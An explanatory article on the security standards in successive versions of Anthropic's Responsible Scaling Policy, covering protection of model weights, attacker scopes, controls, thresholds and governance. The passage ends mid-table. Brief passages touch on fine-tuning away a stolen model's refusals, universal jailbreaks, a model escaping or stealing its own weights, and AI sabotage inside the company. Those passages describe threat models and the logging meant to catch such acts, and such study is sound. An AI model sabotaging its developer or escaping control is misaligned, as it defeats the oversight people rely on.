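# Anthropic's AI Safety Level (ASL) security standards in successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy

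## What do Anthropic's security standards protect, and when do they apply?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The RSP is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from the company's own models. Part of it covers how hard it should be for an outsider or an employee to steal a copy of a model. Until 2026 Anthropic graded that protection in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security for models that could do more harm. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

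### Model weights and their theft

The standards mainly protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Customers only send text to a server and get text back, so Anthropic can scan the traffic for misuse and close accounts. It can't monitor a stolen copy running on other machines. The copy still refuses dangerous requests, because that behavior is stored in the weights, but a thief can remove it by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples.

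Under Anthropic's first definition of ASL-3, a model qualified if it had certain dangerous abilities either as it stood or after extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could almost certainly fine-tune away any trained refusals on that budget. The level also applied if the model was dangerous at any stage of its training, including after pretraining (the long first phase of learning from data), when it has no trained refusals yet. Anthropic therefore called such safeguards "likely irrelevant" to whether a model is ASL-3, and said that the level describes the model's underlying knowledge and abilities. For example, a model that contains the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent needs the same security whether or not it declines to share it.

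A model may refuse a task during a test even though it is able to do it, and a thief could later get it to comply. Anthropic therefore committed to testing with something close to its best techniques for drawing out abilities. It also warned that a company that released the weights of an ASL-3 model might find it difficult or impossible to pass the required red-teaming, in which experts attack the model's safeguards.

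Anthropic thought the theft of an ASL-3 model would create a significant risk of catastrophe through weaponised misuse. It also saw a small risk that the model could survive and spread by itself, if later improvements in post-training made it more capable than estimated. It did not expect an ASL-3 model to steal its own weights, and thought even simple security measures would probably stop one that tried.

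How much theft matters compared with other routes to the same harm is debatable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, includes a remark from May 2025 on the weapons scenario behind ASL-3, in which large numbers of people get access to an unguarded model. Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, a more likely cause than theft. That seems right if the thief keeps the copy private. But a thief who posts the weights online also gives large numbers of people access, and Anthropic cannot patch a leaked copy as it can patch a jailbreak.

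### Levels borrowed from biosafety

Anthropic modelled the ASLs loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model, and required no measures. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought other leading models of the time probably belonged there too. These models showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable, or added too little to what a search engine offers, to raise the risk much. At ASL-3 the risk became substantial. Each level kept the measures of the level below and added its own.

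The analogy is weakest at the top of the scale, because the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs concerned systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in 2023 and left ASL-4 for later.

A model's level also depended on outside circumstances. Anthropic allowed that a model might drop from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if defences against threats such as biological attack improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available. It would not count the existence of equally dangerous models at other companies as a reason to lower the level, because that would invite a race to the bottom.

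In 2023, "ASL-3" could mean either a set of safeguards or a model that needed them. Since version 2.0 (October 2024), it has meant only the safeguards. Anthropic said it made the change to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of sorting whole models into classes.

### Security and deployment

Each ASL has two parts. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the Security Standard covers protecting models, particularly their weights, from unauthorised access, theft and compromise. The Deployment Standard covers safe use of a model by customers and Anthropic's staff.

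The safeguards that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in October 2024, in descriptions it called non-binding, show the difference between security and deployment standards. For security, it planned multi-party authorization for access to weights. An employee would have to give a justification, confirm the request with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. For deployment, it planned classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models that check what a user types and what Claude answers, scoring the answer while Claude is still producing it. Multi-party authorization doesn't stop a paying customer from getting dangerous instructions out of the model, and the classifiers offer no protection once someone has copied the weights to another machine.

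Version 1.0 drew a slightly different distinction, between "deployment risks", which come from active use, and "containment risks", which come from merely possessing a powerful model. Containment risks included the model escaping during internal use as well as someone stealing it. Anthropic had to have containment measures ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, so even a model that was never released could need ASL-3 security. Deployment measures had to be ready before Anthropic used the model, even internally.

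### From capability to standard

The policy committed Anthropic to meeting certain standards if a model had certain capabilities. From version 2.0 on, it called the capability level that triggers stronger protection a Capability Threshold, and the standards Anthropic must then meet the Required Safeguards. Not every threshold raises both the security standard and the deployment standard.

Under version 2.2 Anthropic began with a preliminary check on whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model met that description in either of two cases:

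- its effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, had grown at least fourfold;
- six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

Such a model then went through a comprehensive assessment in which Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It would then raise its protections to ASL-3 and check separately that the model did not need ASL-4.

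Doubt, in other words, was supposed to count in favour of more protection. ASL-3 could apply to a model that nobody had proved dangerous.

Anthropic softened its commitment over time on what it would do if the safeguards were not ready. In 2023, it committed to pause training until they were. In version 2.2, it committed to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

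### The two triggers for ASL-3

Version 2.2 has two thresholds that lead to ASL-3.

A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was concerned that many more people could then do this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. The ASL-3 Security and Deployment Standards both apply at this threshold.

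**AI research (AI R&D-4).** A model reaches this threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Only the Security Standard then rises to ASL-3. Anthropic must also write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explains how the company has reduced them.

The security requirement for AI research does not quite match the danger Anthropic describes. Anthropic wrote in the changelog entry for version 2.2 that the threats at this threshold generally do not depend on stolen weights, and that they involve AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. The threshold requires both an affirmative case and protection against theft, and the affirmative case addresses sabotage much more directly.

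Anthropic's original triggers, set in 2023, were misuse and early signs of autonomous replication. A model would have shown those signs by passing at least half of a set of tasks, such as building a simple worm. In 2024 Anthropic decided that replication ability at that level did not require ASL-3, and made it a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The AI research threshold replaced it as a trigger. A model could at first meet that threshold by either automating the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerating the growth of AI systems. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into separate thresholds and required at least ASL-4 security for the acceleration threshold. Through version 2.2, it set no threshold for cyberattacks but listed them among the capabilities it was continuing to assess.

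Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The research threshold, AI R&D-4, has since proved hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

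Anthropic released version 3.0, the 2026 rewrite, later that month. It kept capability thresholds but stopped tying future ones to numbered standards, and now uses the term ASL only for protections it already maintains. The new threshold for automated research covers, among other things, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic states, based on what it expects from future models, that it has met this threshold. A day earlier the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, had examined models from July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*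 (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Evidently, people with extensive access to the same evidence can disagree about whether a threshold has been met.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, make the main decisions. They judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide what it means for development and release. They then report to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust must both give explicit approval only when a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models make the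 danger unavoidable.

The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, which on a plain reading means the Trust can give its view but cannot veto them. The board also had the final say in 2023, after consulting the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has had firmer powers over external review. It can request a review of Anthropic's risk assessments, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

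In the post that announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework". The company wrote the rules and can change them if it publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, though the reviewers do not judge the results. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed some small lapses of its own, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late.

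Frameworks like the RSP have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond the RSP in separate documents.

### The versions so far

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest. Another revision may follow. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that the company is considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

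| Version | Effective date | What it meant for security |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets ASL-2 against opportunistic attackers and ASL-3 against non-state attackers |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Makes ASL-3 less prescriptive and clarifies which attackers are in scope |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Clarifies which capabilities would need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from ASL-3 |
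| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops fixed lists of controls for future levels |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No new security measures; clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No new security measures; more say for the Trust over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No new security measures; revised threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Lets Anthropic show unredacted Risk Reports to fewer staff (at least 200) |

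## What did the 2023 policy promise for ASL-2 and ASL-3 security?

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to harden its security against opportunistic attackers at ASL-2. At ASL-3, it committed to make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing model weights. It made a weaker commitment about states, that "advanced threat actors (e.g. states) cannot steal them without significant expense". An appendix lists the controls for both levels.

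### ASL-2 and the White House commitments

The ASL-2 security requirements largely restated voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other AI companies had made to the White House two months earlier, in July 2023. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* reproduces the text, which commits companies to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, especially with regard to cybersecurity and insider threats, and to give access only to people whose jobs require it. Anthropic used almost the same words in its ASL-2 section. It also promised a programme for detecting insider threats and a suitably secure environment for storing and working with the weights. It described the controls in the appendix as a superset of the July commitments.

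The talk of intellectual property fits Anthropic's view that merely possessing a 2023 model created no significant risk of catastrophe. But its security chief, Jason Clinton, was already thinking further ahead. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, from late 2023, he said he spent almost half his time protecting the one file that holds Claude's weights, and that the company worried much more about the technology spreading to bad actors than about losing valuable property.

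Anthropic did not define "opportunistic" in version 1.0. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gives ransomware and mass phishing as examples in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Attackers like these go after whatever is easy. ASL-2 therefore offered no assurance against attackers who targeted Anthropic specifically, such as the rival companies and nation-states mentioned as likely thieves in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a briefing on the July commitments by the law firm WilmerHale.

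### Who counts as a non-state attacker

Anthropic defined non-state attackers in a footnote as both "persistent and opportunistic", and gave hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial espionage as examples. The main step up from ASL-2 is defending against persistent attackers, who keep trying after their first attempt fails. Lapsus$, a hacking group that Ladish describes as not far from a bunch of teenagers, would clearly count as a non-state attacker of this kind. It broke into the chipmaker Nvidia by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools, and stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees.

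The footnote excludes "a small number (~10)" of non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic did not name these groups or say how it counted them. They presumably belong with the "advanced threat actors", because the policy gives states only as an example of that category. If so, Anthropic promised to make theft expensive for them, but not unlikely. The boundary is hard for outsiders to apply. For example, a corporate espionage team is in scope, but one that works for a company with close ties to its government might not be.

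Anthropic's (2023) post introducing the policy named both terrorists and state actors as people who might misuse a model to create bioweapons, but ASL-3 covers the two very differently. Anthropic expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first, and left it to higher ASLs to keep models from making states and the ten or so excluded groups more destructive.

### How much is a "significant expense"?

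Making theft expensive for a state is different from preventing it. Anthropic gave no figure for the expense and did not say whether it meant money, staff, time or the loss of hacking tools that stop working once detected.

The promise may require very little. Ladish explains that breaking into well-maintained systems often takes a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered. Each use risks revealing the flaw, and the attacker may then have to spend millions of dollars to find another. In his view, advanced states can compromise almost any target, but the expense forces them to choose their targets carefully. If he is right, stealing from almost any company with up-to-date software already costs a state a significant amount, and Anthropic could have met this part of the standard with ordinary good security practice.

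Whether an expense is significant also depends on the value of what is stolen. VentureBeat, citing a report by RAND, an American research organisation, notes that a thief gets the use of a full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. A few million dollars would be a lot for a criminal gang but a bargain for a government that would otherwise have to train such a model itself. Anthropic could have promised that theft would cost a state more than training a comparable model, or that an independent team with a stated budget would try to steal the weights and fail. Both are difficult to measure, but outsiders could at least have argued about whether Anthropic had met them.

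Even a successful theft would not show that Anthropic had broken its promise, since the thief might have spent heavily on it. The public might also never hear of the theft. Most of the targets on leaked American intelligence lists do not appear in public reports of breaches, so Ladish believes that most state intrusions go undetected. In February 2024 he said he expected states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies, though he gave no specific case.

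Anthropic had good reason not to promise more, since a promise to keep out the most capable states would not have been credible. It had roughly 300 employees in late 2023, and Ladish guessed that full protection against such states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. The appendix is even more cautious than the main text, and says only that, at ASL-3, labs should "provide some defense against state-level attackers".

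### The controls in the appendix

Anthropic introduced its lists of ASL-2 and ASL-3 controls with the words "We commit to the following security themes". The ASL-3 controls add to those for ASL-2. Anthropic used "must" for some controls and "should" for others. Technical standards often use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but Anthropic did not define either word, so it is unclear how much freedom "should" left the company.

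| Theme | Level | "Must" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and software | ASL-2 | Regular reviews of suppliers' security | Frequent management of software updates |
| | ASL-3 | Tamper-proof process for building and releasing software; frequent updates | Inventory of all software components; security-minded hardware makers |
| Premises | ASL-2 | None | Visitor logs; office access controls; security keys for sensitive work |
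| | ASL-3 | None | Sweeps for intrusions; hardened servers and devices |
| Staff | ASL-2 | Rapid response to incidents | Access tied to job roles |
| | ASL-3 | Red team that helps test for insider threats | Multi-party controls; only allowed software on staff computers |
| Segmentation and access to weights | ASL-2 | Strict rules on copies of weights; storage only on approved systems | Access only from approved devices |
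| | ASL-3 | Central, restricted storage; secure design of cloud networks; notice to staff that the company monitors their use of weights | Access through managed interfaces instead of downloads; no direct access for third-party services |
| Monitoring and testing | ASL-2 | Outside validation, such as a SOC 2 audit; continuous search for vulnerabilities | Watch for attempts to copy the model through queries; bug bounties; external reviews |
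| | ASL-3 | Limit on queries for each set of credentials; no use of the model that could bypass monitoring | Checks for intruders already inside; penetration tests; honeypots |

A company that guards its own network well can still lose its secrets through a supplier. Ladish gives the example of Chinese hackers who reached the designs of the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure companies on the project. Anthropic addressed this at ASL-2 with reviews of its suppliers. At ASL-3 it added a software inventory, which shows which systems need attention when somebody finds a flaw in a common component, and cryptographic signatures, which let a server confirm that nobody has altered a program since the company built it.

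For these checks Anthropic referred to two existing schemes, the US government's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and the Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) explains that together they give a deployed model a "chain of custody", so that anyone checking can trace it back to its developer. Anthropic thought the schemes would carry over easily because models are produced and deployed much like other software.

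The controls on premises are fairly conventional. Visitor logs record who has been in the building, and security keys are small devices that staff need in addition to a password. The sweeps at ASL-3 check the premises for signs of intrusion. Hardened servers resist attackers with physical access to the machine.

For staff, ASL-2 includes mandatory, regular security training and access based on a person's job. ASL-3 lists multi-party controls, which stop one employee from acting alone. In the July post, Anthropic had called two-party control "necessary to secure advanced AI systems" and recommended it for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. It had also said that small AI companies could manage it. Yet the September policy listed multi-party controls only at ASL-3, and there as a "should" rather than a requirement. Claude 2 may still have had them, since Anthropic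 said in July that it was already putting two-party controls in place, but the ASL-2 text did not require it to finish doing so.

Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot easily reach the rest. The "zero trust" design that Anthropic mentioned for ASL-2 complements this by checking each request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. Rules on copies matter because every copy of the weights is another target. With indirect access, at ASL-3, researchers work with the model through controlled software and never hold the file. This control probably protects best against a dishonest employee or a hacked laptop, but it too is only a "should", whereas telling staff that the company monitors them is a "must".

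Some of the monitoring protects the model's abilities rather than its weights. In a distillation attack, someone imitates a model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic planned to watch for these attacks at ASL-2 and to cap queries per set of credentials at ASL-3. It also planned to use honeypots at ASL-3. These are decoy systems that no employee has a reason to open, so any visit suggests an intruder.

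The appendix requires some outside scrutiny. It lists SOC 2, a common type of independent audit of a company's security controls, as well as "mandatory external reviews" at ASL-2. Anthropic did not say that either would test how hard the weights are to steal. External audits of the safety measures as a whole appear only in its early sketch of ASL-4.

### Escape and training secrets

Version 1.0 puts these security commitments under "containment", which also covers a model escaping by itself. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to escape, so the ASL-3 containment measures are mostly about theft by people. The controls most relevant to an escape are among the deployment measures. Anthropic would log all internal use of an ASL-3 model, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for, among other things, unexpected attempts by the AI to act in the real world.

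Containment at ASL-3 also meant that Anthropic would share information about training techniques and hyperparameters (settings developers choose, such as how fast a model learns) only with staff who needed it. A competitor or hostile group with this information might build a dangerous model without stealing any weights. By September 2023 Anthropic had started to classify its proprietary data, but it had yet to fully compartmentalize access to code, which it aimed to do before ASL-3.

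### Security before training

The rule that containment had to be ready before training is hard to apply because a model may become dangerous during training before anyone tests it. Anthropic therefore planned to test for ASL-3 abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic also aimed to make the tests trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. A model that only just avoided triggering one test would have four times as much effective compute by the next, which is still only about two thirds of the dangerous amount. This margin depends on Anthropic setting the trigger points correctly, and it admitted that designing such tests was a young science.

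If a test triggered and the ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would activate it and carry on. Otherwise it would pause training and analyse the model:

- If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place.
- If the model had already passed into ASL-3, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive and the security chief, would consider deleting them.

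Early in the policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with the safety measures. That wording alone would let Anthropic keep training a model as long as the model was not released, but the detailed procedure required it to stop training if containment measures were missing. The one exception was that Anthropic might substantially loosen the restrictions, after consulting governments, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

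The security requirements might never have halted training, because the appendix mostly lists measures that Anthropic could take whenever it chose to pay for them. None depends on a scientific discovery, so a company that started early enough would never have to stop. Still, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a model reached ASL-3 before the security did, Anthropic had to wait. This gave it a good reason to build the security early, but the rule would not help much if the required security was too low.

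### Outside readings and the promised lists

In an early outside review, *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared version 1.0 with the British government's guidance for AI companies and recommended that other developers adopt the same commitment to pause. They described the required cybersecurity as "basic" at ASL-2 and "intermediate" at ASL-3. They also suggested that at higher levels Anthropic add measures such as security operations centres, whose staff watch for incidents around the clock. From ASL-3 onwards, they called for outside verification of Anthropic's model tests, but not of its security claims.

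People who worked on security were more worried about the industry as a whole. Sella Nevo of RAND told VentureBeat that AI companies were not on track to protect their weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most labs were fairly secure against opportunistic attackers but not fully secure against well-resourced non-state groups. By that estimate, a typical lab would have met the ASL-2 standard but not the ASL-3 standard. Ladish was by then judging Anthropic from outside, and he noted that its security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people.

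Outsiders had few details for a better estimate. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights*, its answer to a request from the British government, refers readers to a blog post for the company's practices. Anthropic describes the appendix to version 1.0 as a high-level summary based on a forthcoming report by Nevo, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and others. It promised to publish fuller lists of the measures it had implemented, one for ASL-2 and one for ASL-3, once that report was out.

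Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published an interim version of *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2023 and the final report in 2024. The fuller ASL-3 list had still not appeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024.

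## What changed when the standards were rewritten in October 2024?

In version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its list of required ASL-3 security controls with a statement of which attackers it had to keep out and a commitment to show, under four criteria, that its protection was good enough. The list of ASL-2 controls barely changed. Anthropic also withdrew its promise about states that target it specifically, and it no longer had to finish ASL-3 security before training a model that needed it.

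### Who ASL-3 has to stop

Under section 4.2 of the policy, Anthropic's measures must make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic did not say how often an attack could succeed, or how much an attacker would have to spend, before this stopped being true. It then sorted attackers into two lists. ASL-3 covers:

- hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause;
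- criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime;
- terrorist organisations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- Anthropic's own employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised;
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad techniques not aimed at a particular target.

It does not cover:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by compromising an insider or with a novel attack chain (a new series of steps, each of which opens the way to the next);
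- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop novel attack chains using zero-days.

The new lists are much more precise than the 2023 footnote, which gave only three examples of non-state attackers. The 2023 version included employees in its controls but not in its definition of attackers. Read literally, the exclusion for about ten groups also became slightly narrower. For example, ASL-3 would cover a militia with a government's money but only ordinary hackers in 2024, which it did not in 2023.

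Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully add to the harm they can do. A state with its own weapons laboratories presumably gains little from a model that helps someone with an undergraduate degree. But that testing was to assess models against the ASL-4 thresholds, which Anthropic had not yet written. It added a threshold for state weapons programmes in March 2025, before it activated ASL-3.

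The reasoning is weaker for a model that can automate AI research, because a state might very much want one. Anthropic already expected to need protection against states at that threshold. The reasoning also depends on a state not passing a stolen model to a group it supports.

### What became of the promise about states

In 2023, Anthropic treated all states alike and promised that none could steal its model weights without significant expense. In 2024, it distinguished between broad state campaigns and state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic.

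Both the 2023 and 2024 versions cover a terrorist group that hires hackers to steal a model capable of helping it make a biological weapon, unless the group is one of the ten or so exceptions. Anthropic promised in 2023 that such a theft was "unlikely" to succeed. In 2024 it promised to be "highly protected" against one, and it is hard to say which promise is stronger.

Version 2.0 explicitly covers attacks in which an intelligence agency sends the same infected email to thousands of technology companies and waits to see who opens it. Version 1.0 covered them indirectly. If such an attack had worked, the state would have obtained the model weights without significant expense, which Anthropic had promised to prevent.

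The same agency then decides that it wants Claude in particular. If it spends a year and several zero-days on the operation, neither version commits Anthropic to stopping it. But it might instead send one engineer a well-written fake email and get in with widely available tools. That theft would have broken Anthropic's 2023 promise because it cost the agency little, but it is probably out of scope in the 2024 version because a state specifically targeted the company.

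"Probably" is necessary because Anthropic mixed two tests, whether an attack is targeted and whether it is novel. It explained "non-targeted techniques" as "not novel attack chains", which would put the fake email back in scope. A state that used a newly discovered flaw against thousands of companies at once would fit neither list, because its attack would be novel but not targeted at Anthropic.

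In the changelog, Anthropic said these changes "clarified" which attackers were in scope, but they removed targeted state operations from that scope. This probably weakens protection only slightly in practice, because criminals also send fake emails to engineers and Anthropic still has to stop those attacks.

### What Anthropic has to show

The four criteria tell Anthropic what its case must address, but they mostly leave open what result would count as a pass.

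Threat modeling means working out who might attack, what they would go after and how they might reach it. Anthropic cited the MITRE ATT&CK Framework, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used, as an example of good practice. The natural evidence is a document that traces the routes from each kind of attacker to the weights, along with a plan for revising it. A reviewer could check the document for missing routes. In 2023 Anthropic had promised a list of security defences but no such analysis.

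Security frameworks, the longest criterion, requires Anthropic to align its controls with industry standards and extend them where needed. It covers three kinds of control:

- Perimeters and access controls keep intruders away from the weights. Anthropic expected these to include encryption, physical and cloud security, and as little access to the weights as possible.
- Lifecycle security keeps tampered components out of the systems used to develop models. Anthropic expected a software inventory, checks that programs are genuine, and care in buying hardware.
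- Monitoring finds intruders and weaknesses. Anthropic expected software updates on staff devices, product testing, logs, and traps for attackers.

Evidence could include a record of everyone who can reach the weights, or a test in which someone tries to run an unapproved program. But Anthropic introduced each group of measures with the words "We expect this will include", so it could leave out a measure and argue that the rest were enough.

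The same criterion contains the standard's only numerical target, an expectation that roughly 5-10% of employees would work on security or "security-adjacent" matters. This would be easy to verify from payroll records if Anthropic defined "security-adjacent". According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety, Anthropic had already put the share at around 8% in May 2024, so it was within the range five months before publishing it. A percentage of staff is also an odd measure of security because it falls when the company hires more people for unrelated work, such as sales.

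Anthropic also promised to align "where appropriate" with existing guidance. It named RAND's report on securing weights, joint advice from the American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies, and several general standards. One LessWrong commenter called these references a "grab bag". To the commenter, SOC 2 seemed out of place beside NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which they considered a much higher standard. An auditor could test Anthropic against either, but the policy doesn't specify how much of each Anthropic has to follow.

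For audits, Anthropic must "develop plans" to assess its security programme and share the findings with management. It expected independent checks of its threat modeling, tests of a sample of its controls, and periodic attacks by outside experts who are well known in the industry and recognized in competitions. The reports from this work would be the best evidence for the whole standard. Read literally, though, the criterion requires only plans, so a company could meet it before any audit had taken place.

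The last criterion covers third-party environments, such as a partner's servers. Anthropic must document how its models meet the other criteria there, even if the partner has different safeguards. The evidence would be a separate account for each partner, ideally with test results. In 2023 Anthropic had wanted software to keep third-party services from accessing weights directly, and its contracts had to require similar safety measures from distribution partners. People later disagreed about whether cloud providers' own staff count as attackers.

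Anthropic puts all this into a Safeguards Report as an "affirmative case" that it has met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and must review it at least once a year. Before going ahead, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection.

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement as posted to LessWrong, identified the new Responsible Scaling Officer as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. A commenter there argued that the chief executive could not declare a model safe by himself and could only veto a case his staff had already made. That seems a fair reading of the procedure, but the staff who write the case work for him, and he has a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

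### ASL-2 and copying through queries

In October 2024, Anthropic described the goal of ASL-2 security as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". In 2023, it had written that labs should defend weights and code against opportunistic attackers, without the qualifiers "likely" and "most". The new wording is probably more honest, since no company stops every such attack, but it also makes it harder to show that Anthropic has failed to meet the standard.

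The ASL-2 controls hardly changed. Anthropic sorted the 2023 sentences under six headings, from supply chain to operations, and kept every "must" and "should" except one. As a result, ASL-2 is now more specific than ASL-3, even though it is the lower standard. For example, ASL-2 still requires strict rules on copies of the weights, while ASL-3 includes only an expectation of "weight access minimization and monitoring".

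The rewrite removed the 2023 plan to watch for distillation and other attempts to copy the model through queries. Anthropic explained in the changelog that distillation was still a concern for more capable models, but models under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. This makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, since a copy of a harmless model should also be harmless.

The duty does not reappear at ASL-3, although the same reasoning implies that it should. The 2024 standard covers the theft of weights and omits both distillation and the query limits in version 1.0. Anthropic might still have used such limits, but they were no longer part of the policy.

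### From security before training to interim measures

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to have ASL-3 containment ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. Version 2.0 also covers cases where a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't finished. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can then approve interim measures, which must give the same level of assurance as the standard but be faster or simpler to set up. For security, Anthropic gives the example of storing the model weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The two executives share their plan with the board and the Trust but don't need approval from either.

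If interim measures can't reduce the risk enough, Anthropic has to delete the weights as a last resort, though it says such steps "should rarely be necessary". The 2023 version only required senior staff to meet and consider deletion.

The October 2024 policy kept a narrower commitment to pause training. If tests show that a finished model needs ASL-3 security and Anthropic doesn't have it yet, Anthropic can keep that model under interim measures and start training a successor. It must stop when the successor becomes as capable as the first model, and wait until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard doesn't have to be ready for training to continue.

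One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the announcement worried that Anthropic could leave a model on interim measures more or less indefinitely, because the policy has no provision for what happens if the full standard proves unworkable. The limit on training partly addresses this worry. On a plain reading, Anthropic can train a more capable model only if it meets the full security standard, so a company that competes on new models could not stay on interim measures for long.

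The rewrite also made a model more likely to cross a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin from its tests and lengthened the regular testing interval from three months to six. It argued that the science of testing was too immature to predict the right margin, and that the three-month schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Both reasons are plausible, but the quality of the interim measures matters more without the margin.

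Anthropic's one early target was to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or come close, by the time a model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This checkpoint replaced the 2023 trigger for autonomous replication.

### The planned controls and the missing lists

On the same day, Anthropic published descriptions of 17 security controls it planned for ASL-3. They include many of the details missing from the new standard. Staff devices that miss critical updates lose access until someone patches them. The security team reviews every change to infrastructure, and a council of executives oversees the programme. Several 2023 commitments also reappear, often in more detail.

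| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Non-binding plans (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
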